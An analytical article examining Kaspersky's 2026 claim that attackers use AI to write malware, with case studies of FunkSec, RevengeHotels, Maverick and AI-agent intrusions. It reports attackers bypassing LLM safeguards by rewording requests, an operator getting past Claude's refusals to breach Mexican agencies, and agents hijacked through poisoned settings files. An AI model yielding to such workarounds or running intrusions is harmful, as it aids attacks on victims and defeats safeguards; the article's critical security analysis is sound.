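# Kaspersky's March 2026 report that attackers increasingly use AI to write malicious code

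## What Kaspersky published in March 2026

On 5 March 2026 the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky published *Advanced threat predictions for 2026*, a short chapter of its yearly Security Bulletin. The chapter covers how skilled attackers worked in 2025 and what they would probably do in 2026. Georgy Kucherin, who wrote it, is a senior researcher in Kaspersky's Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT), which investigates the more sophisticated attacks. Kucherin (2026) wrote that attackers are adopting AI coding tools, that this is "rapidly becoming standard practice", and that they will increasingly use AI to build whole malicious programs. If this is right, it matters because the skill and time needed to write malicious programs have long limited who can attack and how often.

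Malware is software written to harm, spy on or steal from the people whose machines it runs on. A malware attack usually happens in stages. The victim opens an attachment or a fake installer, which starts a small program called a loader. (Kaspersky's researchers also use "infector" and "downloader" for these early stages.) The loader fetches or launches the implant, which stays on the machine and does the attacker's work. A loader may be a few dozen lines of code, but an implant often has to receive commands from its operators, survive a restart and avoid detection. A loader written by an AI is therefore weak evidence that an AI can write an implant.

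Implants differ in what they do. A remote access Trojan, or RAT, lets an attacker control the machine remotely, including opening files and running commands. An infostealer collects passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallet keys and similar data, and sends them to its operator. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, and the gang behind it demands money for the key needed to open them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

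An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, long-running attack group, often tied to a state. GReAT tracks more than 900 such groups and operations. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text and code that can write either on request. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, and their makers train them to refuse requests for malicious code, with mixed success.

### Kaspersky grades its own forecasts

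The first half of the chapter reviews eight predictions that Kaspersky made for 2025. Kucherin marks seven of them "fulfilled". He marks the other, that attackers would plant hidden backdoors in widely used AI models, "not fulfilled" and reports no confirmed case.

The seven include a forecast that state-affiliated attackers would broaden their use of AI. As evidence, he cites BlueNoroff, a state-linked group that he says used AI to develop malware and in some of its other work. He also cites Maverick, a banking Trojan that spread over WhatsApp, as a sign that ordinary criminals were doing the same.

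Nobody outside the company checks these verdicts, and the chapter sets no test that a prediction had to pass, so the company can interpret its predictions loosely. "Broadening" means an increase from one year to the next, but a single state-linked group shows only that such use exists. Measuring an increase would require knowing how many groups were doing it in 2024 and the year after, and Kucherin has no figure for either year. Maverick is criminal rather than state-linked, so it doesn't bear on the forecast.

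Some of the other verdicts are just as loosely supported. Kaspersky had predicted that APT groups would turn to internet-connected household and office devices. As evidence, it cites a wave of infections by Mirai, a well-known family of malware for such devices, and attacks on a flaw in smart-home systems, but it names no APT group in either case. It had also predicted that malware in the programming languages C++ and Go would adapt to open-source software. Part of the evidence is Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected more than 500 packages on npm. But npm is a library of JavaScript code, and Kucherin had already used the same worm to confirm a different prediction. Kaspersky did report one failed prediction, though, and some of the successes have definite evidence. Kucherin supports the forecast that APT groups would use deepfakes by citing a campaign against South Korean targets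 in which the attackers sent AI-made military identity cards.

So "fulfilled" means roughly that GReAT saw at least one example in 2025 that fit the heading, which is useful to know but much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

### The five passages on AI

The second half contains eight forecasts for 2026, five of which involve AI. Of those five, only the forecast that AI "will increasingly be used to fully develop malicious implants" includes named cases of attackers using AI.

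Kucherin writes that AI assistants have made programming faster and easier, and that attackers can use them too. He argues that the safeguards in LLMs are often weak, and that fairly simple changes to the wording of a request can get around them. An LLM can therefore write large parts of an implant, or all of it, from the basic skeleton of the program to its working modules. He says that FunkSec, a group whose malware steals and encrypts data, relies heavily on AI-assisted tools. He also cites the 2025 RevengeHotels campaign, in which attackers used LLMs to write a significant portion of the infector and downloader.

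The heading is a forecast, but the sentence containing "rapidly becoming standard practice" describes how attackers work now. Across both halves of the chapter, Kucherin names four examples of AI-assisted malicious code: BlueNoroff, Maverick, FunkSec and RevengeHotels. In the RevengeHotels case, AI wrote part of the early-stage code rather than a whole implant. For FunkSec, the chapter cites "heavy reliance" without stating how much of the malware an LLM wrote. The four examples establish that attackers use AI this way, but not that most attackers do or that the number is rising quickly, both of which the claim about standard practice requires.

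The chapter gives no count, share or rate of AI-written malware for any year. It would help to know what share of the malware families GReAT analyzed in 2025 showed signs of LLM-written code, and what share did in 2024. GReAT follows more than 900 groups and operations, so it could presumably have given a rough figure, at least for the cases it examined closely. The signs may be too unreliable to count, which would be a reasonable explanation, but Kucherin doesn't give it.

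The other four passages are forecasts with little or no observation behind their AI part.

Kucherin expects AI to make it harder to attribute attacks to the person, group or state behind them. Analysts have relied on coding style and on language slips, such as mistakes typical of native speakers of a particular language. Code, comments and phishing messages from an LLM tend to lack such quirks. Kucherin distinguishes this loss of clues from a false flag, which is a clue that attackers plant to throw suspicion on someone else. The mechanism is plausible, but he cites no investigation that failed because of it.

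Kucherin next discusses rootkits, which are implants that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There they can see almost everything, and antivirus software struggles to remove them. Rootkits that take hold while the machine is starting up are called bootkits. Both became rarer after Windows tightened its checks on drivers, but Kucherin has observed attackers returning to them lately. He adds that writing one used to take deep knowledge of the operating system's internals, whereas an LLM can now supply basic code and guidance. He claims only that AI reduces the expertise one needs "to experiment with kernel-level malware". Experimenting is much easier than producing a rootkit that works on a current Windows machine, and he names no rootkit that an AI helped to write.

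The passage on AI agents is about attacks on AI. An agent is an LLM-based program that carries out tasks by itself, and companies give some agents wide access to their systems. An attacker who broke into one could alter its standing instructions so that it downloaded malware every time it started. A human may have written all of that malware, so the scenario isn't relevant to the claim about AI-written code, although retellings tend to conflate the two.

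The last passage is about crypters, tools that change a malicious file's appearance but not its logic so that antivirus software misses it. An LLM could go further by rewriting the program in another language or with a different structure while keeping its effect. Kucherin concludes that AI "may" replace crypters, but again he cites no case of attackers having made the switch.

### How the claim travelled

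Four days after the chapter appeared, PrimeTel, a Cypriot telecommunications company, published a retelling on its website, *How AI is wiping cybercriminals fingerprints clean* (2026), which is much more dramatic than the original. Kaspersky returned to the subject more soberly in the summer. On 28 July it issued a release for the Middle East on the threats of the first half of the year (Kaspersky, 2026), and two days later it issued almost the same text for a region that also includes Turkey and Africa (Kaspersky, 2026). The wording shifted as follows.

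| Subject | Kucherin, 5 March | PrimeTel, 9 March | Kaspersky, 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a malicious program LLMs write | They "can be used to generate substantial portions, or even the entirety" | They are "currently being deployed to construct massive portions" | They are "capable of generating substantial portions" |
| Style of AI-written code and messages | "Tends to be neutral and standardized" | "Entirely sterile, standardized" | No mention |
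| AI rewriting of malware | AI "may replace traditional crypters" | It is "rendering traditional crypters obsolete" | Rewriting makes code "harder to detect"; no mention of crypters |

PrimeTel presented possibilities as facts. The July releases are mostly more cautious. They omit the phrase about standard practice and the suggestion that an LLM can write an entire implant. Kucherin said AI wrote "a significant portion" of the RevengeHotels code, but the releases mention only "portions". They are less cautious than he was about rewriting, where they drop his "may".

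They also rest on the same two cases, FunkSec and RevengeHotels, so Kaspersky added no support for the claim that summer. They cover the first half of 2026, but RevengeHotels is a 2025 campaign. One might have expected a newer case if the practice was spreading as fast as the March chapter described. GReAT may well have had newer cases that it kept for paying customers or separate technical write-ups.

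Both releases quote Sergey Lozhkin, who heads GReAT's work in the Asia-Pacific region and in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Lozhkin expects AI to remain one of the main factors in the threat landscape of 2026. He says it is changing how attackers work and speeding them up, and that it cuts the time and cost of developing and adapting malicious tools. Attackers can therefore revise their tools faster and operate on a larger scale, and he says defenders should prepare for quicker changes of tactics. The quotation may not be new, because PrimeTel had attributed every one of these points, in the same order, to Kucherin in March.

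PrimeTel printed a paraphrase, so the match can't be confirmed word for word. But Kucherin's chapter doesn't contain the remarks, or PrimeTel's account of investigators turning to server infrastructure and patterns of behaviour instead of coding style. Most likely, Kaspersky sent out a press text in March with a quotation from Kucherin, then reused the quotation in July under Lozhkin's name, as companies commonly do. The two men's statements therefore shouldn't count as two experts reaching the same view.

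The wording shifted again in August, when the South African technology site Gadget reprinted much of the release as *AI advances malware threat* (2026). Gadget wrote in its summary line that LLMs are "generating substantial portions of malicious software", but kept Kaspersky's "capable of" in the article itself. Anyone searching for confirmation of the March claim will find the chapter, PrimeTel's article, two company releases and Gadget's version, all based on the same two cases.

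In *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*, Gibson (2026) reported on 4 December that Kaspersky's experts now expect attacks through AI agents to become commonplace, with human attackers setting goals and supervising. They also expect attackers to rely on freely downloadable models whose safeguards anyone can remove, so controls at the big AI companies will do little to stop them. Gibson lists seven trends but does not assess the March forecast about whole implants. She quotes Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads Kaspersky's AI research centre, as saying that exact predictions even a year ahead have become "nearly impossible". This uncertainty also applies to the March forecasts, which could as easily prove too cautious as too bold.

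### Who is speaking

Kaspersky says GReAT has more than 35 experts in Europe, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. They analyze complex attacks, look for unreported software flaws, track particular groups over the years and work with police forces. Kucherin's chapter draws on this kind of work, in which a few people study a few cases closely.

Kaspersky's large numbers come from a different source: its security products, which run on customers' machines and report what they block. The company pools these reports in the Kaspersky Security Network and uses them to count attacks. Kaspersky says it stopped 75.8 million attacks from online sources in the Middle East in the first half of 2026. That total includes blocked attacks whether or not AI was used to write the code, so it is not evidence about AI-written malware, even though it appears a few lines above the passage on AI. Gibson's article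 reports that by May 2026 GReAT had found more than 92,000 attacks with malware or unwanted programs disguised as popular AI services. This figure is not evidence about AI-written malware either, because it counts attacks that used AI as bait.

Kaspersky has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection, and people buy more of it when they think the danger is growing. The company ends its July releases by recommending its Kaspersky Next product line as able to detect AI-assisted attacks. Kucherin names no product in his chapter, but says security software will have to adapt faster. Kaspersky's competitors in other countries have the same interest, so this is a reason to ask the whole industry for figures rather than to single out Kaspersky.

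On 20 June 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) that Kaspersky, which is based in Russia, could no longer sell antivirus and other security products in the United States or to Americans elsewhere. The bureau called the ban the first of its kind. It let the company keep supplying updates to existing customers until 29 September 2024. It also added two Russian companies and one British company in the Kaspersky group to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. Earlier measures had already removed Kaspersky's software from federal systems in 2017.

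The bureau gave four reasons for the ban. The Russian government has jurisdiction over Kaspersky and can demand information from it. Antivirus software has deep access to the machines it protects, so employees could pass customers' data to Russia. The company could use its products to install malicious software or hold back updates. Other firms build Kaspersky's code into their products, so it may end up on sensitive systems without anyone there knowing. All four reasons concern what the software could do on customers' machines, and the bureau made no finding that Kaspersky's published research is inaccurate.

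The ban may indirectly affect that research. In 2024 the bureau put Kaspersky's customers at over 400 million users and 270,000 companies. But Kaspersky can't sell or update its products in the United States, so it presumably sees much less of what happens on machines there. Kucherin's claims about attackers in general are based on the places where Kaspersky still has customers and investigators.

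How much these concerns matter depends on the claim. If GReAT reports that an LLM probably wrote a certain downloader, other laboratories can get the file, examine the code and disagree, wherever Kaspersky has its head office. Russian jurisdiction would be a bigger worry in a report that accused a government, or in the choice of which groups to expose and which to leave alone. The passages on AI-written malware accuse no government by name. Other laboratories can't check the phrase "rapidly becoming standard practice" in the same way, because there is no file to examine. Readers have to rely on what GReAT happened to see and on its judgement of how typical that was, and here Kaspersky's sales interest is a better reason for caution than its Russian location.

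## What counts as malware written by AI

Kucherin doesn't define AI-written malware, and companies and journalists use "AI malware" for at least five different things. In two of them, an LLM helped write the malicious program. In the other three, AI is used in some other way, and a human may have written all the code.

| Term | Meaning | Does the March claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted malware | The author used an LLM for some of the code and made the main decisions | Yes |
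| AI-generated malware | An LLM wrote most or all of the code | Yes |
| LLM-enabled malware | The program calls an LLM while it runs, whoever wrote it | No |
| AI-run intrusion | An AI agent carries out some or all of the break-in, using whatever malware the attackers have | No |
| Malware disguised as an AI product | The victim installs a fake ChatGPT or something similar | No |

Kucherin's sentence about "standard practice" concerns attackers who use AI tools in their work, so AI-assisted malware is enough to make it true. His heading makes a much stronger claim, that AI will increasingly "fully develop" implants, which is true only of AI-generated malware. Ordinary programmers use these tools every day, and it would be odd if malware writers did not, so the sentence could be right even if implants written entirely by AI are still rare.

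SilkParasite, a spying campaign against governments in Central Asia, is a recent example of AI assistance. Greig (2026), in *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, reported that the security company Bitdefender had found seven malware families in the campaign, and that the attackers used AI at various points in developing their malware. That description leaves open how much of each program an LLM wrote, so the campaign belongs under AI-assisted malware until someone shows that an LLM wrote most of at least one program.

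### Malware that calls an LLM while it runs

LLM-enabled malware sends a request to a model over the internet and uses the reply. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed two examples with log entries from the second half of 2025.

One is an infostealer, which the team found in three nearly identical versions. It collects browser cookies, file lists and details of the machine, and that part works. It also contains four functions that contact GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model:

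- One requests the name of a technique for avoiding detection. The program writes the answer, for example "Random Delay", in a log file and never carries it out.
- Another requests a way of disguising the program's communications, and again the program only records the name.
- A third requests a waiting time of between one and five seconds. The program does wait that long, but it would have waited two seconds anyway if the model hadn't replied.
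- The last requests a harmless-sounding sentence, which the program attaches to the stolen data along with a label announcing that an LLM was involved.

None of this helps the thief, and the extra traffic makes the program easier to notice. The log nevertheless lists the LLM integration as "100% OPERATIONAL". Unit 42 called it "AI theater". The program sends its stolen data to an address on the victim's own machine, so it may have been only a test.

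In the other example, the model has a real function. The malware is a loader for Sliver, a free tool that security testers use to imitate attackers and that real attackers also use. Before starting Sliver, the loader sends GPT-4 a list of running programs and other facts about the machine to check whether it is safe to proceed. It starts Sliver only if the answer is yes. The answer was no in two logged runs, once because the loader had sent too little information and once because Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, was running. Malware developers normally handle this step with a fixed list of programs to avoid, which analysts can find in the code. Using a model instead hides what the developer wanted to avoid. Even here, only this step uses AI, although the loader's log incorrectly labels the Sliver payload "AI-powered".

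Unit 42 could not determine whether the developers had used AI to write either program. A search of a malware collection for programs that contact OpenAI would find both, but would not show whether AI wrote them. It would also miss most AI-written malware, because a program does not need to contact the model that wrote it.

The classes can overlap, though. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a service that criminals can rent for email fraud. Its fake Adobe, DocuSign and SharePoint pages give the fraudsters access to a victim's Microsoft account. One LLM then reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picks out account numbers and payment deadlines, and another drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's style. The researchers who examined EvilTokens also concluded with high confidence that AI had generated the service's software.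 Strictly speaking, EvilTokens is a fraud service rather than malware, since it runs on the sellers' servers. But malware could also be both AI-generated and LLM-enabled, and a survey that allowed only one label per program would omit one of those facts.

### Attacks that an AI agent carries out

On 2 November 2026 Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by people who probably spoke Chinese. They used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems to find weak points. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the LLM worked from the attackers' own server, where it planned each step and generated the commands. The implant on the victim's machine contained no AI and executed the commands it received.

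Humans chose the targets and broke in manually through a compromised database server. They spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it established itself on the machine and examined it in two minutes, and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers had control of the network's administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

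This is a more serious use of AI than anything in the infostealer, but it isn't evidence for the March claim, because a human could have written the whole implant years earlier and the attack would have gone the same way. The implant also isn't LLM-enabled malware, because it never contacts a model. Unit 42, however, puts malware that an AI controls from a server in the same category as its infostealer and its loader, under "remote decision making". That makes sense for studying how attackers control their malware, but a count of AI features in malicious files would have to exclude the CyberStrikeAI implant.

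Investigators don't always know what the AI did in an AI-assisted attack. Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers planted web shells, small scripts for controlling a server remotely, on three machines within 13 minutes. As The Hacker News reported in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers' server hosted a control page for the AI tool CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft said the page linked the operation to the tool but didn't show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The attackers also revised and tested their own programs during the intrusion, so an AI may have written some of that code as they worked, but the link to CyberStrikeAI doesn't establish that. The tool's owner, ThreatBook, discontinued it in late November because attackers were abusing it.

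The amount of human involvement also varies. Zorz describes another Chinese-linked group that used a different agent system, ARTEX, against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Transcripts that the security company CrowdStrike recovered show the operator stepping in at decision points. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's account of an attack that an AI system ran by itself.

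The best record of how a person and an AI divide the work comes from a case in Mexico. According to Check Point Research, a single operator broke into nine government agencies there between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered files from the operator's servers showing 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands executed by the AI across 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the break-ins and GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen data, then used that analysis to give Claude new tasks. Claude refused at first, but the operator got around its refusals. Schneier noted in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic later investigated and banned the accounts involved.

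The Israeli company Gambit Security reported that the operator stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The recovered files are better evidence of how the operator worked than of the damage.

In the Mexican case, Claude wrote malicious code, including exploits, which use a flaw to get into a system or gain more control over it. An attacker may use an exploit only once, while an implant has to keep working unattended on someone else's machine. The case therefore supports the general point that attackers get usable code from LLMs, but it doesn't show whether an LLM can build the kind of program in Kucherin's heading.

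### AI as bait and AI as a way back in

Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 92,000 disguised attacks from January to early May 2026. Fake ChatGPT applications accounted for 49% of them, and fake versions of Claude and Gemini for 18% each. The total includes "potentially unwanted applications", a category for nuisance software such as programs that show advertisements, so some of these attacks didn't involve malware.

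Kaspersky also found more than 15,000 malicious files posing as AI agent software, including banking Trojans, spyware and downloaders. A banking Trojan written in 2019 would count towards these figures if a criminal gave it a ChatGPT icon. The figures reflect how many people want AI products and will install them from untrustworthy sources. This is a real danger, and skilled groups exploit it too. In May, GReAT found the APT group Silver Fox distributing fake Claude applications for Windows, macOS and Linux.

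Counts of malware disguised as AI services are easy to mistake for counts of malware written by AI, especially when they rise. In June, the Russian technology site CNews reported in *«Лаборатория Касперского»: число кибератак с вредоносным ПО под видом ИИ-сервисов* (2026) that Kaspersky had found a fivefold increase in 2026 in attacks on small companies using malware posing as AI services. Shortening this to "AI malware up fivefold" would make it sound like confirmation of the March claim.

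Attackers can also abuse an AI agent that the victim already uses, as in Kucherin's forecast about agents that download malware every time they start. Programmers face a related risk because coding agents read settings files in a project's folder. An attacker can hide a malicious settings file in a shared project and wait for someone to open the project. Check Point Research found flaws in Claude Code, now patched, that let such a file run commands before the programmer could read them. Both risks come from using agents and exist whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

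### Share, component and decisions

Even when an LLM produced at least some of a malware program's code, "written by AI" is ambiguous. It can refer to how much of the code the LLM wrote, which part it wrote, or who decided what the program should do.

Kucherin's phrase "substantial portions, or even the entirety" refers to the share of the code, but lines of code are not equally important. Much of any program is routine work such as reading settings and keeping logs. An LLM could write 90% of an implant while a human wrote the 10% that keeps it hidden. Kucherin says the AI-assisted parts of the Maverick banking Trojan included the logic for decrypting certificates and some supporting routines. This is an example of AI assistance, but it is very weak evidence of how the rest of Maverick was written.

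It therefore helps to know which component the LLM wrote. Talos, the research group of the American technology company Cisco, investigated a Chinese-speaking criminal group that attacks web servers and found its working files in an open folder on one of the group's servers. The group had used AI to write an attack manual and several scripts. One script downloads an implant called SPECTRE to a hacked server, starts it, checks that it arrived and tries another method if the download failed. The scripts were clearly useful to the criminals, but they aren't evidence that AI wrote SPECTRE. The group also used QuasarRAT, a freely available remote access Trojan, and Meterpreter, which comes with a well-known hacking toolkit, so it had no need for an AI to write either of them.

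In judging whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks, the most important question is whether the person or the LLM made the decisions. Suppose one person asks an LLM for a program that steals passwords and uses whatever comes back, while another designs the program, tells the LLM what each part must do and rejects the bad versions. The LLM may have written every line in both cases, and the finished file may not show which person made it. Both people saved time, but only the first got a working program without knowing how to build one.

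### Four hard cases

If a Russian speaker writes an implant by hand and asks an LLM to translate the comments (notes in the code that have no effect when the program runs), the implant is still human-written malware. It isn't even AI-assisted, because the LLM contributed none of the working code. But an analyst may well take the fluent, tidy comments as a sign of AI, and a statistic based on such signs would then include programs that no AI helped to write.

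Leaked source code is harder to classify. Several ransomware programs have had their code made public over the years, and other criminals reuse it. If one of them has an LLM reorganize the code, the LLM may have produced nearly every line of the new version, although the original developers worked out how it encrypts files and avoids detection. The new version is best classed as AI-assisted if it still works the way they designed it. A strict count of lines would class it as AI-generated, which has some merit if the LLM translated the whole program into another language. The choice matters because an LLM could easily turn one leaked program into a thousand different files, which a laboratory might report as a thousand pieces of AI-generated malware or as one old program with many new versions. The larger number would be relevant to antivirus companies, which have to recognize every version,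 but it would badly exaggerate how many new implants AI had created.

When an LLM writes a loader that delivers a RAT the attacker bought, only the loader is AI-generated, so the two files need separate labels. It is fair to call this "a campaign with an AI-generated loader", but wrong to call the whole campaign "AI-generated malware". RevengeHotels is close to this case, since Kucherin credits LLMs with much of the infector and downloader but no other component. The choice of label can also change a statistic. If a laboratory examined 100 campaigns and found that an LLM wrote the loader in 30 of them and the implant in two, it could truthfully report that 30% of campaigns used AI-written malware, but the figure relevant to Kucherin's heading would be 2%.

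Finally, an experienced programmer might write a detailed specification for an implant and have an LLM write all the code to match. VoidLink, an attack framework for Linux, is a real program of roughly this kind. It counts as AI-generated even though a human made the main decisions, because the definition depends on who wrote the code. Programs like this would support Kucherin's forecast about whole implants, but they would be poor evidence that beginners can now build one, since the specification may have taken as much expertise as the code once did. A rise in AI-generated malware could therefore come entirely from skilled people working faster.

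## The cases Kaspersky relied on

Kucherin describes each of his four examples in only a few sentences, but Kaspersky had already published a longer account of each. The company did not conclude in any of them that an LLM had written a whole implant. Kucherin left out a fifth case that Kaspersky had just reported on, an infostealer called Arkanix. Most of the evidence is the style of the code, which can't reliably show that an LLM wrote it because people also write tidy or clumsy code.

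### FunkSec

FunkSec was a ransomware gang that emerged in late 2024. According to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), it claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware gang that month. It demanded unusually small ransoms, sometimes only $10,000, and sold stolen data cheaply. Its ransomware, written in the programming language Rust, switched off the antivirus software built into Windows, deleted the system's backup copies and encrypted the victim's files.

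Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025), a press release from 3 July, credits the gang with a "sophisticated technical architecture" and lists three signs that an LLM had written parts of its code:

- Some comments were generic stand-ins, such as "placeholder for actual check".
- Commands for different operating systems didn't fit together.
- The program declared functions that it never used.

Kaspersky's explanation is that an LLM combines pieces of code without removing what the program doesn't need. The company wrote that its analysis "shows" the gang using generative AI, but in the next sentence it wrote only that many parts of the code "seem" to be machine-written. It also reported "clear signs" of an LLM in two side tools, a password generator and a program for flooding websites with traffic.

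All three signs are faults. A comment that reads "placeholder for actual check", for example, probably means the program doesn't perform the check. Kaspersky called the ransomware sophisticated for other reasons. A single file could steal and encrypt data, a password turned on the theft, and the program could stop more than 50 processes and clean up after itself.

Check Point Research had examined the ransomware six months earlier and rated it much lower than Kaspersky did. It concluded that the author was inexperienced and probably Algerian. Ransomware typically calls each of its main functions once, but FunkSec's called many of them two to four times, and called its folder-by-folder encryption function five times. Some of the repetition came from copies of the same code with different fixed values, including "RansomwarePassword123". The ransomware's list of programs to shut down, which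 Kaspersky described under "advanced evasion", includes Spotify, Notepad and the VLC media player.

Other analysts found worse problems. Pasca (2025), in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, found that version 1.5 tries to download a picture from the image-sharing site Imgur to use as the victim's wallpaper, and encrypts nothing if the download fails, so Imgur could have disarmed that version by deleting the picture. The program also copies itself to every drive it finds and reports each one as a USB drive without checking whether it is one. Zezula (2025), a researcher at Gen Digital, the company behind Avast antivirus, wrote in *Decrypted* that samples of the ransomware "mostly fail to work".

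The case for AI assistance is still fairly good because it includes evidence beyond the code. Check Point Research noticed that the gang's published scripts had long comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The gang also linked its ransomware to AI in its posts and released a chatbot for criminal use.

It is unclear how much of the ransomware's code AI wrote. Zezula reports that the gang put AI's contribution at about 20% of its operations, but those included phishing templates, so the figure isn't AI's share of the code. Bitdefender's *FunkSec* describes a post in which a member called Sentap said it was nonsense that AI had "whipped up" the ransomware. A gang may exaggerate its use of AI to get attention or play it down to look competent, so neither statement is strong evidence.

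The victim numbers are even less reliable. They come from FunkSec's own leak site, where the gang named victims and threatened to publish their data. Check Point Research found that some of the data had appeared in earlier campaigns by hacktivists, who hack for political causes. Bitdefender counted more than 120 claimed victims but found that other gangs had already attacked many of them. FunkSec had obtained the stolen data and was threatening to release it again. Bitdefender therefore thought that the gang's own code had hit far fewer organizations than the 80 or more FunkSec first claimed.

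Zezula's timeline also suggests that many of the 85 victims that made FunkSec notorious may never have encountered its AI-assisted ransomware. The first victims appeared on the gang's leak site on 4 December 2024, but the earliest known sample of the ransomware reached VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, only on 31 December. Zezula infers that the gang began by stealing data and added encryption later.

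FunkSec's last known victim dates from 15 March 2025. On 29 July Avast released a free tool for recovering victims' encrypted files. It had been working with police to help victims privately and went public because it considered the ransomware dead. Kaspersky had called FunkSec "a particularly concerning threat" less than four weeks earlier. When Kucherin cited the gang almost a year after its last known victim, he listed what the ransomware could do but didn't mention that it often failed or that a free recovery tool existed.

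### RevengeHotels

RevengeHotels, also known as TA558, has been stealing the card details of hotel guests and travellers since 2015. Kaspersky's *RevengeHotels* covers the group's campaigns from the summer of 2025, which mainly targeted hotels in Brazil. The group emailed reservation desks about unpaid invoices, and later sent fake job applications. The emails linked to what looked like a document-storage site, which downloaded a script whose name began with "Fat", from *fatura*, Portuguese for "invoice". When a hotel employee opened the script, it started a second one, which fetched a downloader. The downloader then fetched the implant and a loader to run it in the machine's memory.

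Kaspersky thought an LLM had written much of the first script and the downloader, and gave four reasons:

- The code was clean and well organized.
- It had placeholders where the attackers could insert their own values.
- Detailed comments accompanied almost every action.
- These parts had little obfuscation, meaning changes that make code hard to read, while the rest of the code had plenty.

This is better evidence than the faults in FunkSec's code, because Kaspersky could compare the scripts with the group's earlier work. The older samples had a different structure, more obfuscation and no comments. An LLM would explain the change in style, although a new programmer could too.

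The company wrote that the code "appears" or "seems" to come from an LLM and gave no level of confidence, although it had "high confidence" that RevengeHotels was behind the campaign. In March, Kucherin dropped the hedge and wrote that LLMs "were used to generate" the code.

Kaspersky's own conclusion also goes further than its evidence. Kaspersky credits LLMs with helping the group write phishing emails and expand into new regions. But the only expansion it describes is from Portuguese-speaking targets to Spanish-speaking ones, and its list of the group's earlier victims includes Argentina, Mexico, Spain and three other Spanish-speaking countries. It also doesn't explain what in the emails pointed to an LLM.

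The implant was VenomRAT, a commercial product built on the free QuasarRAT. Criminals sell a lifetime licence for up to $650, even though its source code has leaked. Most of the difficult parts of the attack are features that RevengeHotels got from VenomRAT's developers. VenomRAT lets the attackers control the machine through a hidden desktop and steal files. It disables Windows' antivirus software and restarts itself if someone stops it. It also checks twenty times a second for programs that an analyst might use to examine it, and shuts them down.

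The group had already been using customized versions of existing remote access Trojans for years, including RevengeRAT, NanoCoreRAT and NjRAT, and later XWorm. It therefore seems to have used the LLM for some of the scripting it previously did itself. Kaspersky doesn't give a number of victims or report that the campaign has ended.

### Maverick

The Maverick banking Trojan targets Brazilians. Kaspersky's *Maverick* describes how the Trojan arrived over WhatsApp in a ZIP archive, with a message telling the victim to open it on a computer. A shortcut file in the archive started a series of loaders that ran almost entirely in memory. One branch of the attack took over the victim's WhatsApp account and sent malicious files to their contacts. The other installed the Trojan, which waited for the victim to visit any of 26 bank websites, six cryptocurrency exchanges or one payment platform. Its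 operators could then watch the screen, record keystrokes and display fake login windows.

Kaspersky's products blocked 62,000 Maverick infection attempts in Brazil in the first ten days of October 2025. That figure doesn't show how much AI contributed to the campaign. Maverick spread with the help of WPPConnect, an open-source tool for automating WhatsApp, and people opened the files because they seemed to come from someone they knew.

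Kaspersky gives very little evidence that AI helped write Maverick's code. In its key findings, it states without qualification that Maverick's developers used AI, "especially in certificate decryption and general code development". In its conclusion, it is equally sure about the certificate code but uses the weaker phrase "may also indicate" for the rest. It doesn't mention AI when it explains how Maverick decrypts a certificate to secure its connection to the attackers' server, and it doesn't say anywhere in the text what about the code suggested an LLM.

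It would also be surprising to find something new in the certificate code, because Kaspersky lists the use of an encrypted certificate as one of the similarities between Maverick and Coyote, a banking Trojan it documented in early 2024. Kaspersky suspects that Coyote's developers rewrote much of their own program to make Maverick. An LLM may well have helped with the rewrite, but it would have had an existing design to follow.

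Trend Micro's *Unraveling Water Saci's New Multi-Format, AI-Enhanced Attacks Propagated via WhatsApp* gives much fuller evidence, but about a different program. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, uses the name Water Saci for the wider campaign of WhatsApp attacks in Brazil. In a later wave, the attackers replaced the script they used to spread the attack, written in the Windows scripting language PowerShell, with a Python version. A Portuguese description inside the new script states that it was converted from PowerShell. The script also prints colourful status messages with emojis, although it runs in the background and the victim isn't meant to notice it.

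Trend Micro called this "compelling circumstantial evidence" that an LLM or another code-translation tool had sped up the conversion, but said it wasn't definitive proof. The new version let the attackers send files in batches and use Edge and Firefox as well as Chrome. However, the banking Trojan in that wave resembled an older family called Casbaneiro. The finding makes it more believable that criminals in this campaign use LLMs, but evidence about Maverick's own code is still missing.

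It is unclear how many people lost money to Maverick. Sophos, a British security company, found that none of the infections it observed in the September wave of the WhatsApp campaign had delivered a banking Trojan, although a few had probably hijacked WhatsApp accounts.

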